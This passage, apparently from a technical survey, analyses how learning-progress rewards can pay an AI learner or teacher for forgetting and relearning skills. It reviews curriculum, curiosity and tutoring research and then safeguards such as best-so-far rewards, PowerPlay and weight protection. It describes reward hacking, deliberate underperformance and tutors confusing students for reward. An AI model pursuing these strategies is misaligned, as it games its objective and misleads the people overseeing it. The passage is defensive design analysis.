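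But the old estimate of progress stays in place until the agent tries the goal again. The full method picks 64 goals per round, a tenth of them uniformly at random, so it randomly picks any particular goal about once every 40 rounds. If a skill had levelled off before it began to fade, the fading could go unnoticed for that long.

According to the same paper, it is best to practise whatever is about to improve most if all tasks matter equally, practice at one task has no immediate effect on the others, and practice does not change what the learner can gain later. The second condition rules out forgetting through interference. Without it, the value of a round of practice is the expected change summed over all tasks, with losses counted as negative. A teacher using this sum could avoid a lesson that would cause more loss than gain, instead of repairing the damage afterwards.

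The language model in Pappalardo and colleagues' method predicts only beneficial effects on other tasks, and they leave harmful effects to future work. Their teacher can respond to a decline only after measuring it.

Predicting the benefits made a large difference when only one goal mattered. Over five runs, the full method reached average success rates of 44% for the dungeon, 17% for 64 pieces of wood and 79% for placing a furnace, compared with 2%, 0% and 0% for a teacher using absolute progress alone. When all 256 goals mattered equally, an agent limited to basic actions ended at a similar level with either teacher. An agent that could use skills learned for other goals reached 31.3% with the full method and 25.5% with absolute progress alone.

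The single-goal experiments also bear on whether to return to a fading skill at all. If the designer cares only about placing a furnace, restoring the agent's ability to find a cow is useful only if it helps with the furnace. The full method accordingly gives a decline little weight when the skill is neither important nor useful for anything important. When Pappalardo and colleagues moved half of the importance from the target to the other 255 goals, the method's success with wood and the furnace fell substantially within the same training budget. That change gave more weight to new learning as well as to lost skills, so it does not isolate the effect of relearning, but practicing any skill the designer does not need leaves less practice for the one that matters.

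## Working out whether the learner can cause its own forgetting

The Minecraft teacher followed a fixed formula, so it had no way to learn that neglecting a skill led to more reward later. Other systems do have a way, and the same reward rule is more dangerous in them. Once a designer has found that a rule would pay for forgetting cycles, the next job is to check whether the system could learn to produce them for the reward:

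1. Identify what the reward trains, meaning the weights or settings that change to bring in more of it. In a system with a teacher and a learner, this is usually the teacher. A learner that earns nothing for its own progress has no reason to fail on purpose.
2. List what that part of the system controls. It might choose the training data, edit stored memories, change the learning rate or answer the test questions.
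3. Work out whether any of these could cause a loss that the reward doesn't fully charge for and that later training can reverse.
4. Estimate how many steps the loss and the recovery take, and compare that with how far ahead the training process looks. Include any outer process that selects among several learners.

If any of these checks rules out the cycle, the system can't learn it as a strategy. Skills may still fade by accident, and even a short-sighted system will earn reward by restoring them.

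### Ways to lose a skill

The easiest way for an agent to make itself forget a skill is to stop practising it. The agent gives up no reward as long as it can earn progress on other tasks in the meantime, but the loss is slow and hard to control. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that learns several skills, such as reaching for a cube, pushing it and picking it up. In one run, while training on other skills, the agent lost one it had already mastered. Because the program counts a decline as progress, it then selected that skill for practice more often. The researchers gave more weight to a second experiment, which simulated a broken sensor, because forgetting "cannot be triggered". That is too strong as a general claim, since neural networks often do lose skills after long neglect. But if experimenters who controlled the whole training run could not produce the loss on demand, an agent that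 controls only its own actions would struggle to make plans that rely on it.

Sanati and colleagues point out that some forgetting occurs even when the training data come from the same mix throughout, so a designer can't conclude from forgetting alone that the agent's choice of tasks caused it.

A learner can lose a skill faster by training on material that overwrites it than by waiting for it to fade. The robot whose single network forgot how to bite whenever it practised bashing could do this in one round, provided it had learned which activities interfere with each other. A teacher that writes its own exercises has more options, because it can also write misleading ones.

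An agent that can edit its own memory or settings may be able to lose a skill without any training. Agents built on language models, for example, often depend on written instructions as well as on the model's weights. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly edits an agent's prompts, tools and rules and tests the results. On a set of telecoms tasks, it added a reminder to the instructions in each of five consecutive rounds. The agent's compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then fell to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. The program checked every edit, but each did too little harm to be flagged. The researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although the edits changed instructions and not weights. The loss was not a goal of the system. But deleting the conflicting reminders would probably reverse it at once, so a program rewarded for clipped progress could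 complete a cycle of forgetting and relearning in very few rounds.

The last way is to score badly while still able to do the task. The daughter with the French tutor could leave half her test blank in November and fill it in again in December. Her score would change without any change in her competence, though earlier sections treated the two as the same. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives an example from a model trained on a reward with known loopholes. From its starting state, the model took 164 steps to begin exploiting the loopholes consistently. The researchers then switched to a reward for what they wanted, and the measured rate of exploitation fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03. After 80 steps they switched back, and exploitation returned to a sustained level in 22 steps.

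The behaviour had almost disappeared from the measurements, but much of what produced it was still in the network. There is no sign that the model was hiding anything, because the training had suppressed the behaviour. But if a score can drop almost to zero and return in about an eighth of the original time, repeating that cycle is a quick way to earn progress rewards. An agent that answers its own test can do this, but a teacher can't do it by itself because it doesn't answer the test.

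### The delay between the loss and the reward

How much relearning a skill later is worth to an agent depends on the discount factor and on how long forgetting takes. Suppose clipped progress would give a reward of 0.6 for relearning a skill that takes 500 steps to fade from neglect. When the agent stops practising, the later reward is worth 0.6 × γ⁵⁰⁰. With γ = 0.99 this is about 0.004, so almost any other source of reward outweighs it. With γ = 0.999 it is about 0.36. If the agent could forget the skill just as thoroughly in five steps by training on something that interferes with it, the reward would be worth about 0.57 even at γ = 0.99.

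The agent also has to complete enough cycles of forgetting and relearning for training to connect the two. A discount factor close to one doesn't help if the whole run is only long enough for two or three cycles.

Setting γ to zero, so that the agent learns only from its immediate reward, may not be enough to rule out the strategy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show why in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. The tutor's contract shows only that an incentive is present.

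Krueger and colleagues studied systems that change their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They did not study forgetting, but a learner that forgets and relearns similarly changes its own future training problem so that later reward is easier to get.

One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action:

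| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Whatever the agent did last time, cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Giving up a skill to earn reward for recovering it involves a similar tradeoff. An agent with γ above 0.5 does better by cooperating, while one with γ = 0 should always defect, which earns it −0.5 per round. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with γ = 0 using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and as expected, the agents almost never learned to cooperate.

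The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several agents side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The agents still had γ = 0 and the reward was unchanged, but with large populations they now often learned to cooperate. Cooperation was more likely with larger populations and with shorter intervals between replacements.

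The outer loop compared the agents only on the last step of each interval, so it was not adding up reward over a longer period. Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop relied on a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to score 0, while a habitual defector scores −0.5. The loop copies the higher-scoring agent without calculating future rewards.

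To separate the two explanations, they tried an outer loop that trained the agents on their total reward over several steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, again with a discount factor (γ) of zero. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw the rewards for cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, and its estimates for the two actions stayed close together. So a discount factor of zero may not make a learner short-sighted, even without an outer loop.

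A second test, on prediction, showed the same pattern. The learner predicted two random numbers with an average of zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them made that prediction worse but removed the randomness from the other number on the next step. Ordinary training almost never led to high guesses, while population-based training often did.

The same thing could happen to a teacher that picks tasks by a simple formula. Suppose a designer runs 20 copies of such a teacher with different settings and keeps the copy with the highest total clipped progress. In the earlier example, a learner that went through ten extra cycles earned 7.2 and one that stayed competent earned 0.6, although both ended with the same error. The designer would keep the settings that caused the most forgetting, even if none of the teachers looks ahead. A researcher who compares runs by their reward totals makes the same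 selection by hand.

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of its sacrifice. This reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level, although it was still as high as 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. Swapping did not work well in their simulated news site, where population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. To work for forgetting, swapping would have to separate a teacher from the learner it had neglected. It would not help when an agent is rewarded for its own progress, because the agent would still have forgotten the skill after moving to another environment.

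The later paper *MONA* (2025) uses short horizons as a deliberate safeguard, training an agent to optimise only over a short horizon and leaving longer-term judgement to an overseer's approval. In one experiment, the agent started out always exploiting a multi-step loophole in a small simulated environment. Short-horizon training removed the exploit in about as many steps as the agent needed to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The agent already knew the exploit, so the training must have worked by removing the reward for it, not by keeping the agent from finding it. The experiment tested only the agent's own training, without an outer loop that selects among agents, so it doesn't answer Krueger and colleagues' warning.

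### Four common arrangements

The checks give different answers depending on how the designer has divided the work between parts of the system.

| Arrangement | What the reward trains | How that part could cause a loss | Could training link the loss to the recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A controller with a separate world model | The controller | By avoiding practice or seeking data that overwrites a skill | Yes, with a high enough discount factor |
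| A short-sighted bandit teacher | Only its running estimates | By the tasks it sets | Normally not, unless something selects among teachers |
| A teacher trained by reinforcement learning | The teacher | By the tasks it sets or the lessons it writes | Only if the learner's loss lasts into a later reward |
| One network in both roles | The network that takes the test | By any of the routes above, including bad answers | Yes, with a high enough discount factor |

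The controller with a separate world model is Schmidhuber's design from 1991. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) is a later example. One of its models learns to predict what will happen next from the current situation, without information about the agent's action. The controller earns reward for the information this model gains in an update, and learns to value situations by the discounted reward they lead to. The reward compares the model before and after an update only in the current situation, so damage the update does to predictions in other situations doesn't reduce it. If the model is a neural network that forgets, such a controller has an incentive to cause forgetting, some control over it, and a training method that accounts for future reward. Its main obstacle is that it can affect the model only through the data it collects, which makes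 forgetting slow and uncertain.

A *bandit* is a program that repeatedly chooses among options by estimating the reward from each, without modelling how its current choice affects later rewards. Matiisen and colleagues' teachers are bandits, so they can't plan a cycle of forgetting and relearning, but they can fall into one, for example by alternating between biting and bashing lessons that each undo the other. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises a related concern that agents with many goals may use their resources to prevent forgetting instead of learning anything new.

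When one network fills both roles, the same weights choose what to practise and produce the answers that determine the reward. If the network learns its predictions only by reducing their error, every update pushes it towards better answers, and the progress reward affects only its choice of tasks. If the progress reward also trains the answers, giving a deliberately bad answer before a good one can earn reward, and training can reinforce that pattern. A designer can check which case applies by tracing which outputs the reward adjusts.

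*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent language-model systems that train a question-writer and a solver together. Some reward the writer for questions of moderate difficulty instead of for progress. This removes the reward for recovery but creates another incentive to forget. The writer gets no reward for a topic if the solver answers every question on it correctly. If the solver's accuracy falls to a half, the writer gets reward for the topic again, and continues to get it for as long as accuracy stays there. Rewarding the solver for correct answers works against this incentive.

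The same paper tested a moderate-difficulty reward with separate copies of a model as teacher and solver. One of three teachers trained this way produced questions from which students made little or no progress on the target problems. The range of questions also narrowed, from the equivalent of about 35 distinct concepts for the untrained model to about 11. So a teacher can be rewarded for questions that teach students little, but the experiment doesn't show a solver forgetting because forgetting was rewarded.

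### Teachers rewarded for a learner's gains

A teacher trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for its student's improvement comes closest to the tutor in the earlier example. Researchers have recently built several, mostly with language models as both teacher and student. Whether such a teacher would gain by first confusing its student depends on what happens to the student afterwards.

Sundaram and colleagues make two copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They use mathematics problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts, so direct training on them gives it almost nothing to learn from. The teacher never sees these problems. Each round of training works as follows:

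1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 practice questions with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the student trains on the questions for ten steps.
3. The program tests the trained student and the untrained one on the same sample of 64 hard problems. The teacher's reward is the difference in accuracy, averaged over several parallel trainings.
4. The student goes back to its state before the practice. If the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds is above 0.01, the program instead keeps the student trained on the best set, and later rounds start from there.

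Suppose the student solves 2% of the hard problems, and a set of bad questions lowers that to 1%. The teacher's reward is −0.01. The program then discards the damaged student and starts the next set from 2% again, so the teacher can't recover the lost reward and gains nothing by confusing the student. If the program instead kept the damaged student and measured the next set against 1%, the teacher could earn the 0.01 back by returning the student to 2%.

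Step 4 still has one small gap. A single extra correct answer out of 64 raises accuracy by 1.6 points, so a new student could replace the old one by luck. If the new student were actually worse, the teacher could then earn reward for repairing the difference. The averaging makes this less likely, and the teacher would have trouble causing it on purpose because it gets the same prompt in every round and training credits each set of questions only with its own result. Skills outside the hard problems can also fade without penalty, but the teacher earns nothing for restoring them.

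The teacher's questions did help. New students trained on the hard problems together with the questions that had led to a replacement solved about 19% of unseen hard problems from the MATH collection in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 9.6% for students trained on the hard problems alone. Yet another language model checked those questions and judged that only 32.8% came with a fully correct answer. The student's results on the hard problems were the only sign that the teacher was helping, and somebody who looked only at the lessons might have concluded that it was sabotaging its student.

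The question takes a different form when a tutor talks to its student, because the student may be confused mid-conversation. *UCO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a tutor to guide a student model through mathematics problems. The student's weights never change, so it can't forget anything in the usual sense, but its answers depend on what the tutor has told it so far. After each turn, a stronger model writes several correct replies the student could give. The program finds the one to which the student assigns the highest probability, takes the logarithm of that probability, multiplies it by a constant and maps the result to a fixed range. The *progress reward* combines this figure with a measure of how closely the student's actual reply resembles a correct one.

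The formula rewards the student's current level at every turn. It doesn't subtract an earlier measurement, although the name suggests a change between turns and the paper introduces the idea as a fall in the student's uncertainty. It also doesn't clip changes, although the U in UCO stands for "unidirectional", which some other papers use for clipped progress.

The difference decides whether confusion would pay. The squeezed figure lies between −1 and 0, with 0 for a student that is certain of a correct reply. Take three turns with made-up values and leave out the similarity measure:

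| Student's figure over three turns, starting from −0.2 | Reward for the level | Clipped reward for the change |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.2, −0.9, −0.2 | −1.3 | 0.7 |

A tutor that confuses the student in the second turn loses 0.7 under UCO's formula. If a designer took "progress" literally and rewarded each rise without penalizing falls, the same tutor would gain 0.7. It would receive that reward within two turns, a horizon that most dialogue training methods easily cover.

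Wei and colleagues add another reward for giving hints slightly less detailed than the ones the student does best with. When a hint is at the right level, this hint reward also rises with the student's chance of a correct reply. It seems to contribute more than the progress reward. With both rewards, tutoring raised the share of problems the student solved by 30.2 percentage points. The gain was 28.6 points without the progress reward and 23.5 without the hint reward. The experiments did not include a version that rewarded changes, so the conclusion about confusion rests on the formula alone.

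Two tutors from October 2026 are rewarded for their students' improvement. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a teacher by reinforcement learning on how much its student improves. To measure the student's unaided performance, the program runs the same student model without the tutoring conversation, so the teacher can't lower this score by confusing the student. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) also uses a student whose weights are frozen, so any confusion ends with the conversation. The paper concludes that a reward for learning gain is the right objective for a tutor but not enough by itself, because how learning is measured determines whether the tutor teaches or just gives away answers. It also warns that a tutor trained against one frozen student may adapt to that student's weaknesses.

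A designer can't restore a human pupil to last week's state. Suppose a company kept training one of these tutors with real pupils, tested each pupil at the start and end of every session, and rewarded the tutor for the difference. As in the tutor's contract, the tutor would be rewarded again for reteaching whatever the pupil forgot between sessions. If the company trained it on its total reward from each pupil over a year, it would have an incentive to cause that forgetting. It would have no such incentive if it were trained separately on each session, because the later reward would not count towards the earlier lesson.

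### Evidence of deliberate forgetting

No published experiment seems to show a learner making itself worse to earn reward for recovering. The closest match in the safety literature is a hypothetical example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where a cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might deliberately create work to earn more reward.

None of the real cases shows a learner that learned to forget a skill so that it would be rewarded for relearning it. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent learned its cycle from the reward but lost no skill. Mittal and Gupta imposed the cycle on their models, and in the Minecraft and CURIOUS runs it was a side effect of training. Krueger and colleagues' agents accepted a loss for a later gain, but they gave up reward in a game rather than a skill.

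This absence is less reassuring because researchers have seldom built systems that could learn to forget and relearn for reward. The programs that reward recovery without penalizing the loss have mostly chosen tasks by a fixed formula, so they have no component that could learn the strategy. The teachers trained on student gains have mostly worked with students that were frozen or restored after each round. Deliberate forgetting is most likely to appear in a controller with a discounted progress reward and a forgetful world model, but experiments on such agents have usually measured exploration, speed of learning or task score, none of which would distinguish relearning for reward from ordinary practice.

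## Making relearning worth nothing: safeguards and their costs

The most direct way to stop rewarding relearning is to reward each level of performance only once. The family could rewrite the tutor's contract to pay ten euros for every point above their daughter's best score so far. Raising her score from 40 to 70 in October would still earn the tutor 300 euros, but raising it from 40 to 70 again in December would earn nothing. A *best-so-far reward* applies the same rule to a program.

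### Paying only for records

Let B(t) be the lowest error in all measurements up to t. The reward at measurement t is B(t−1) − B(t), which is zero unless the learner has just set a record. Since B(0) is the same as E(0), the sum over a run is

[B(0) − B(1)] + … + [B(T−1) − B(T)] = E(0) − (lowest error reached)

The total reward can't exceed the starting error minus the lowest possible error, however long the run. A learner whose error goes 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 earns 0.6 in the first interval and nothing afterwards, even if it keeps repeating the cycle.

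| Successive errors | Signed | Clipped | Best-so-far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 (learn and remember) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 (learn and forget) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 (learn, forget, relearn) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Unlike signed progress, the best-so-far rule doesn't penalize forgetting, so a learner that permanently forgets a skill keeps all the reward it earned. The rule doesn't reward recovery either. If the learner's error has risen from a best of 0.2 to 0.8, it earns nothing until its error falls below 0.2, even if the designer badly needs the old skill back. Kanitscheider and colleagues describe a related failure in exploring agents, known as *detachment*, in which the agent uses up the reward that led it to a place, then forgets how to get there and has no reward left to draw it back.

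One advantage of not penalizing declines in performance is that a learner can get worse for a while on the way to something better and lose only time. Signed progress, which does penalize them, can discourage such temporary declines when the discount factor is low.

Records work best on a joint score. Suppose the robot whose single network can hold biting or bashing, but not both, starts with an error of 0.8 at each and can lower either one to 0.2. Separate records would give a reward of 0.6 for biting and 0.6 for bashing, a total of 1.2, although the robot never has both skills at once. A single record for the average error would give a reward of 0.3, because the average never falls below 0.5.

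Measurement noise can also create false rewards and delay real ones. If the true error stays at 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest of a hundred measurements will be about 0.45. The false reward is therefore about 0.05, far less than the 1.1 that clipped progress would give. But the learner must then beat that low measurement to earn more. If it really improves to 0.47, it may earn nothing until another measurement happens to be low enough, so the reward arrives late and at a random moment. One unusually low measurement could block the reward for the rest of the run. Averaging 25 measurements before each comparison reduces the noise to 0.004 but requires 25 times as much testing.

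A lucky best result can also mislead a teacher that selects tasks by *regret*, the gap between the best and average results on a task. Kanitscheider and colleagues point out that if the best result came from a favourable start, the gap never closes, and the teacher keeps setting a task from which the student has nothing left to learn.

### Two rules from the Minecraft agent

The exploration bonus in the Minecraft experiments combines diminishing rewards with a record rule. For each kind of item, the agent earns 0.5 for the first one it collects in an episode, 0.25 for the second, 0.125 for the third and so on. It earns the bonus for an N-th item only if N is larger than the most of that item it has held at any earlier time in the episode.

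Without this condition, an agent could repeatedly drop a log and pick it up again, earning another 0.5 each time. The condition requires the agent to hold more logs than it has before in that episode, and the halving limits the total for logs to 1 per episode. N has to be the number of logs in the inventory. If it counted pickups, dropping and re-collecting logs would push N past the old maximum. The record resets every episode, so the agent can earn the bonus for the same items again. That is reasonable for a bonus meant to encourage exploration within an episode, but a learning-progress reward with the same reset would reward relearning between episodes.

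The other rule removes an item from the bonus once the agent succeeds more than 10% of the time when asked for it. This keeps the agent from gathering easy items when it should be pursuing a hard one, and it let the experimenters raise the bonus's weight from 0.05 to 0.5. If success later falls below 10%, the program restores the bonus. Kanitscheider and colleagues present this as protection against detachment, since the agent always has a reason to recover a skill it has lost.

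In principle, the restored bonus lets an agent gain more reward by letting a skill lapse. Suppose an agent can collect buckets reliably, and the program makes ten requests per episode, drawn evenly from the 113 items in the target set (107 obtainable and six impossible). The agent can expect about 0.09 requests for a bucket per episode. Each success on request is worth 1, so by failing nine times out of ten it would lose about 0.08 per episode. But it would receive 0.25 in every episode for the first bucket it collected without being asked. The agent could do this while keeping the skill, by not using it on request.

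Kanitscheider and colleagues report no such behaviour, and it would be hard to learn. The running average of success changes over many episodes, while an agent trained on the rewards within one episode has no direct way to connect a failure now with a bonus much later. A teacher that samples by absolute progress would also respond to the drop by setting the bucket task more often, so the agent would miss more rewards by failing. A designer who wants the agent to recover lost skills without this risk can set the item more often and leave out the bonus.

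### PowerPlay: rejecting changes that break old skills

Instead of adjusting the payment, a program can refuse to let the learner lose anything. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposes a system that invents its own tasks. A search procedure generates pairs, each made up of a new task and a change to the current problem solver. It keeps the first pair that passes three tests:

1. The old solver can't do the new task.
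2. The changed solver can.
3. The changed solver can still do every earlier task on record.

The new task may also be an old one with a tighter limit on time or storage, so the system can improve a skill it already has. It never keeps a change that breaks a recorded skill, so there is nothing to relearn.

Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber tried this in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (2012), using a recurrent neural network (one whose connections can form loops) with 1,120 connections. The network moved a small viewing window over a photograph of the city of Lugano. Each task consisted of a set of input numbers and an internal state that the network had to reach before halting. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the network learned 67 new action sequences. Another 273 accepted tasks simplified or sped up what it could already do.

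Testing takes most of the computation. If the program retested every earlier skill each time it added one, 67 skills would need 2,211 retests for the accepted changes alone, and it also has to test many candidates that fail. Srivastava and colleagues reduced the number of retests by recording which connections each task used and retesting only the tasks that used a changed connection. Because the search keeps the first pair it can verify, it favours changes that affect few old tasks. The program randomly picked between 1 and 15 weights to change, but the successful changes altered only 2.9 on average.

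This saving depends on making small changes. When the experimenters checked the network partway through the run, every recorded skill used the same 110 connections, so changing any of those would have required retesting all the skills. Ordinary neural-network training adjusts most of the weights at every step, so the record of connections would save almost no retesting.

The experiment included no externally set tasks, so it shows that the system can add skills without losing recorded ones but doesn't show that those skills are useful. Schmidhuber also lists drawbacks of the method. It adds the easiest skill available, which may delay harder and more valuable ones, and he expects new tasks to become harder to find as the number of skills to preserve grows.

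PowerPlay protects only recorded tasks, but a solver can usually do many things that nobody has tested. If a change breaks an unrecorded skill, the system can later "invent" that skill and count it as new. This can happen only once for each task, because the task is then recorded and protected.

Schmidhuber also describes softer versions. One accepts a change if it lowers the total cost of all tasks so far, which allows a loss on one task if gains on others outweigh it. Another accepts a change if the chance of forgetting any earlier solution is below a chosen limit. That limit applies to each change, so the risk accumulates. If each change has an independent 1% chance of causing forgetting, the probability of forgetting at least one solution over 340 changes is about 97%.

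### Keeping skills in separate modules

A designer can avoid most of the retesting by freezing the parts of the solver that old skills use. In one version of PowerPlay, the system can add new components but never change existing ones. New components can use the old ones, so some knowledge carries over. However, storage keeps growing, and a frozen skill can't improve from what the system learns later.

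Oudeyer and colleagues' robots had a separate expert for each region of experience, for the same reason. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a reward for prediction error. Forgetting increases this reward even without relearning, because the error at a familiar place rises as the predictor forgets it.

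Forgetting can raise a curiosity reward in practice. Every episode of the Atari game James Bond starts with the same screen, so the reward for seeing it should fall over time. With RND, a standard curiosity method that rewards prediction error, it kept rising. An experiment in a small grid world suggested why. When every episode lasted 200 steps, the prediction error at the starting point fell. When each episode was longer than the last, the error rose, because the network trained on more and more other places before it returned to the start. An agent that gets better at surviving can therefore unintentionally make the network forget the beginning of the game, which raises the reward there.

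Hwang and colleagues also measured how much forgetting matters, using a reward based on visit counts rather than a neural predictor. In a maze of six rooms, the agent's average score reached about 0.6. When they shrank every count by 0.1% per iteration, the score dropped almost to zero.

When the prediction error rises above ten times its recent average, FARCuriosity stores the current predictor, along with the observation that triggered the change, and starts a new one. When the agent later sees something very similar to a stored observation, the program brings back the matching predictor. With FARCuriosity, the reward for the opening screen of James Bond stayed nearly constant after an early rise.

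FARCuriosity beat RND in eight of 16 games, with three runs each, and most of those eight had visually varied scenes. Its average score was 13,073 in James Bond, compared with 2,946 for RND, and 9,392 in Frostbite, compared with 2,282. It did worse in Montezuma's Revenge, where Hwang and colleagues suspect that the program split up scenes that belonged together.

This safeguard can still fail in two ways. A recalled predictor keeps training, so it can still forget things within its own part of the game. The store also holds at most 800 predictors, and once it is full, each new predictor replaces the least recently used one. If an agent repeatedly toured 801 regions in a fixed order, and each needed its own predictor, the program would discard each region's predictor just before the agent returned, and the agent could earn the full novelty reward again. Most games needed fewer than 200 predictors,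 but Wizard of Wor reached the limit.

Separate predictors also protect only the reward. The network that chooses the agent's actions can still lose the ability to act well in a place that the predictor still predicts perfectly.

### Rehearsal and weight protection

A single network can retain more if it keeps practising old material. Schmidhuber (2018), in *One Big Net For Everything*, proposes letting a copy of the network learn each new skill, even if the copy forgets others. The original network then retrains on recordings of the new skill and of old skills "still considered worth memorizing". This retraining needs no further interaction with the outside world, but the recordings have to be stored. Somebody also has to decide which skills to keep, and the network may forget the rest.

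If this system had a progress reward, the designer should measure the original network after retraining, not the copy. Otherwise the copy's recovery from temporary losses could look like progress.

*Weight protection* needs no old recordings during later training. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, or EWC. After each task, the program estimates how much the network's predictions on that task depend on each weight. While the network learns the next task, the program adds a penalty to the training error:

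λ × sum over all weights of F(i) × [w(i) − old w(i)]²

F(i) is the estimated importance of weight i to old skills, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The protection keeps important weights close to their old values and lets less important ones change freely.

In *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks* (September 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues compared these approaches. They trained three language models on three sets of mathematics problems, moving from easy to hard. For each level, they measured accuracy right after training on it and again at the end of the curriculum. The table averages the relative drop over the nine combinations of model and problem set. A negative figure means that accuracy on earlier levels improved. This follows the paper's discussion, which treats positive values as forgetting, although its printed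 formula has the opposite sign.

| Method | Average drop | Combinations with less forgetting than the plain curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain curriculum | 1.3% | – |
| Random replay | 1.8% | 2 of 9 |
| EWC | 0.7% | 6 of 9 |
| IV-EWC | −0.7% | 9 of 9 |

IV-EWC, the method the paper introduces, estimates each weight's importance from a selection of informative training examples from the curriculum so far. It did best throughout, but all the effects are small, and each figure is an average of four runs with no measure of spread.

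The poor result for replay may not apply to rehearsal in general, because the program replayed examples only from the level just before the current one, so the easiest material soon dropped out. In a separate test on one model, with a lower learning rate, Yang and colleagues replayed examples from all earlier levels. The average drop shrank from 1.2% to 0.8%, and to 0.5% when they chose the examples by estimated influence on the model. Accuracy over all levels hardly changed.

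Yang and colleagues warn that strong protection can also keep the model using simple methods that suit only the easy problems, so they weaken the penalty at each new level. Their simplified mathematical model doesn't support their claim that the right amount of protection could eliminate forgetting, because its formula contains a remainder that stays above zero whenever the tasks need different weights.

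An example with a single weight shows the conflict. Suppose the best weight is 0 for an easy task and 1 for a hard task, and the loss on each is half the squared distance from its best weight. Training only on the hard task moves the weight to 1, with a loss of 0.5 on the easy task and none on the hard one. Full protection moves it to 0.5 instead, with a loss of 0.125 on each. The average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.125, but neither task has its best weight.

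Rehearsal and weight protection reduce forgetting without changing the reward rule. They help less if the agent can control them. An agent that selects its own replay examples, or sets the strength of weight protection (λ), could leave a skill unprotected and earn reward for relearning it, so the designer should prevent the agent from changing these settings.

### Measuring with a compressor that does not learn

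In *Coherence Progress*, Schaul, Pape and colleagues separate how interesting the data is from how much the learner has improved, two things that compression progress mixes together. They measure the first with a fixed compressor, such as an ordinary file-compression program that starts from the same state every time. Because a fixed compressor never learns, it can't forget a pattern and find it interesting again, as they note an imperfect learner may.

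Let l(a) be the compressed length of a set of data a. The similarity of two sets is the number of bits saved by compressing them together:

s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a and b together)

The *coherence* of a history is the average of this similarity over the ways of dividing the history into two parts. *Coherence progress* is the increase in coherence when a new observation arrives. Suppose an agent sees the same incompressible string of 1,000 bits over and over. It earns nothing for the first copy, 500 bits for the second, 250 for the third, and 125 for the fourth. The total never exceeds 1,000 bits, no matter what the agent forgets between copies. But the program must keep the old observations, because if it deletes them, the agent can earn the same reward again.

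Schaul and colleagues tested the measure on Wikipedia articles. Starting from the article on humans, a program repeatedly added the animal article that raised coherence most, and its first choices were chimpanzee, hippopotamus, jaguar and leopard. It never chose a blank article, a scrambled one or a repeat. Calculating the measure exactly takes a lot of computation, because a history of 40 articles can be divided in about a trillion ways. The researchers instead averaged over 200 random divisions, and the estimate became noisier as the history grew.

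This measure no longer rewards learning, so an agent can earn reward by gathering related data even if it learns nothing from it. The agent can also manufacture such data. Suppose it generates a random string of 1,000 bits and then copies it. In half of all divisions the string and its copy fall on opposite sides, so the copy raises coherence by about 500 bits. The agent can repeat this with new random strings, earning about 500 bits each time, without limit. A fixed compressor therefore blocks the cycle of forgetting and relearning but allows one of generating noise and copying it. The measure is better suited to a program that chooses data for a learner than to an agent that can generate its own data.

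### When the world has changed

All these safeguards limit the reward for recovering a skill, but sometimes a skill stops working through no fault of the learner. Suppose a robot's gripper wears down and its grasping error rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The robot has forgotten nothing, and the designer wants it to learn to grasp with the worn gripper.

Signed progress on a fixed set of grasping trials already gives the robot a reason to relearn grasping after its gripper breaks. The penalty for the drop in performance doesn't reduce the reward available for relearning, just as with a skill that has already faded. Cancelling the penalty would only give the robot a reason to break its gripper. The case for cancelling it is stronger if the program measures progress only when the robot tries to grasp, because the robot could then avoid the penalty by not trying.

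A best-so-far reward works badly when the world changes. If the robot can't get its error below 0.3 with the worn gripper, it can't beat its old record of 0.2 and never earns another reward for grasping. The designer has to replace the record if the world has changed, but not if the robot has forgotten. One way to tell these apart is to save a frozen copy of the robot's program when it sets a record, and later test that copy under current conditions. The copy's error on that test becomes the new baseline.

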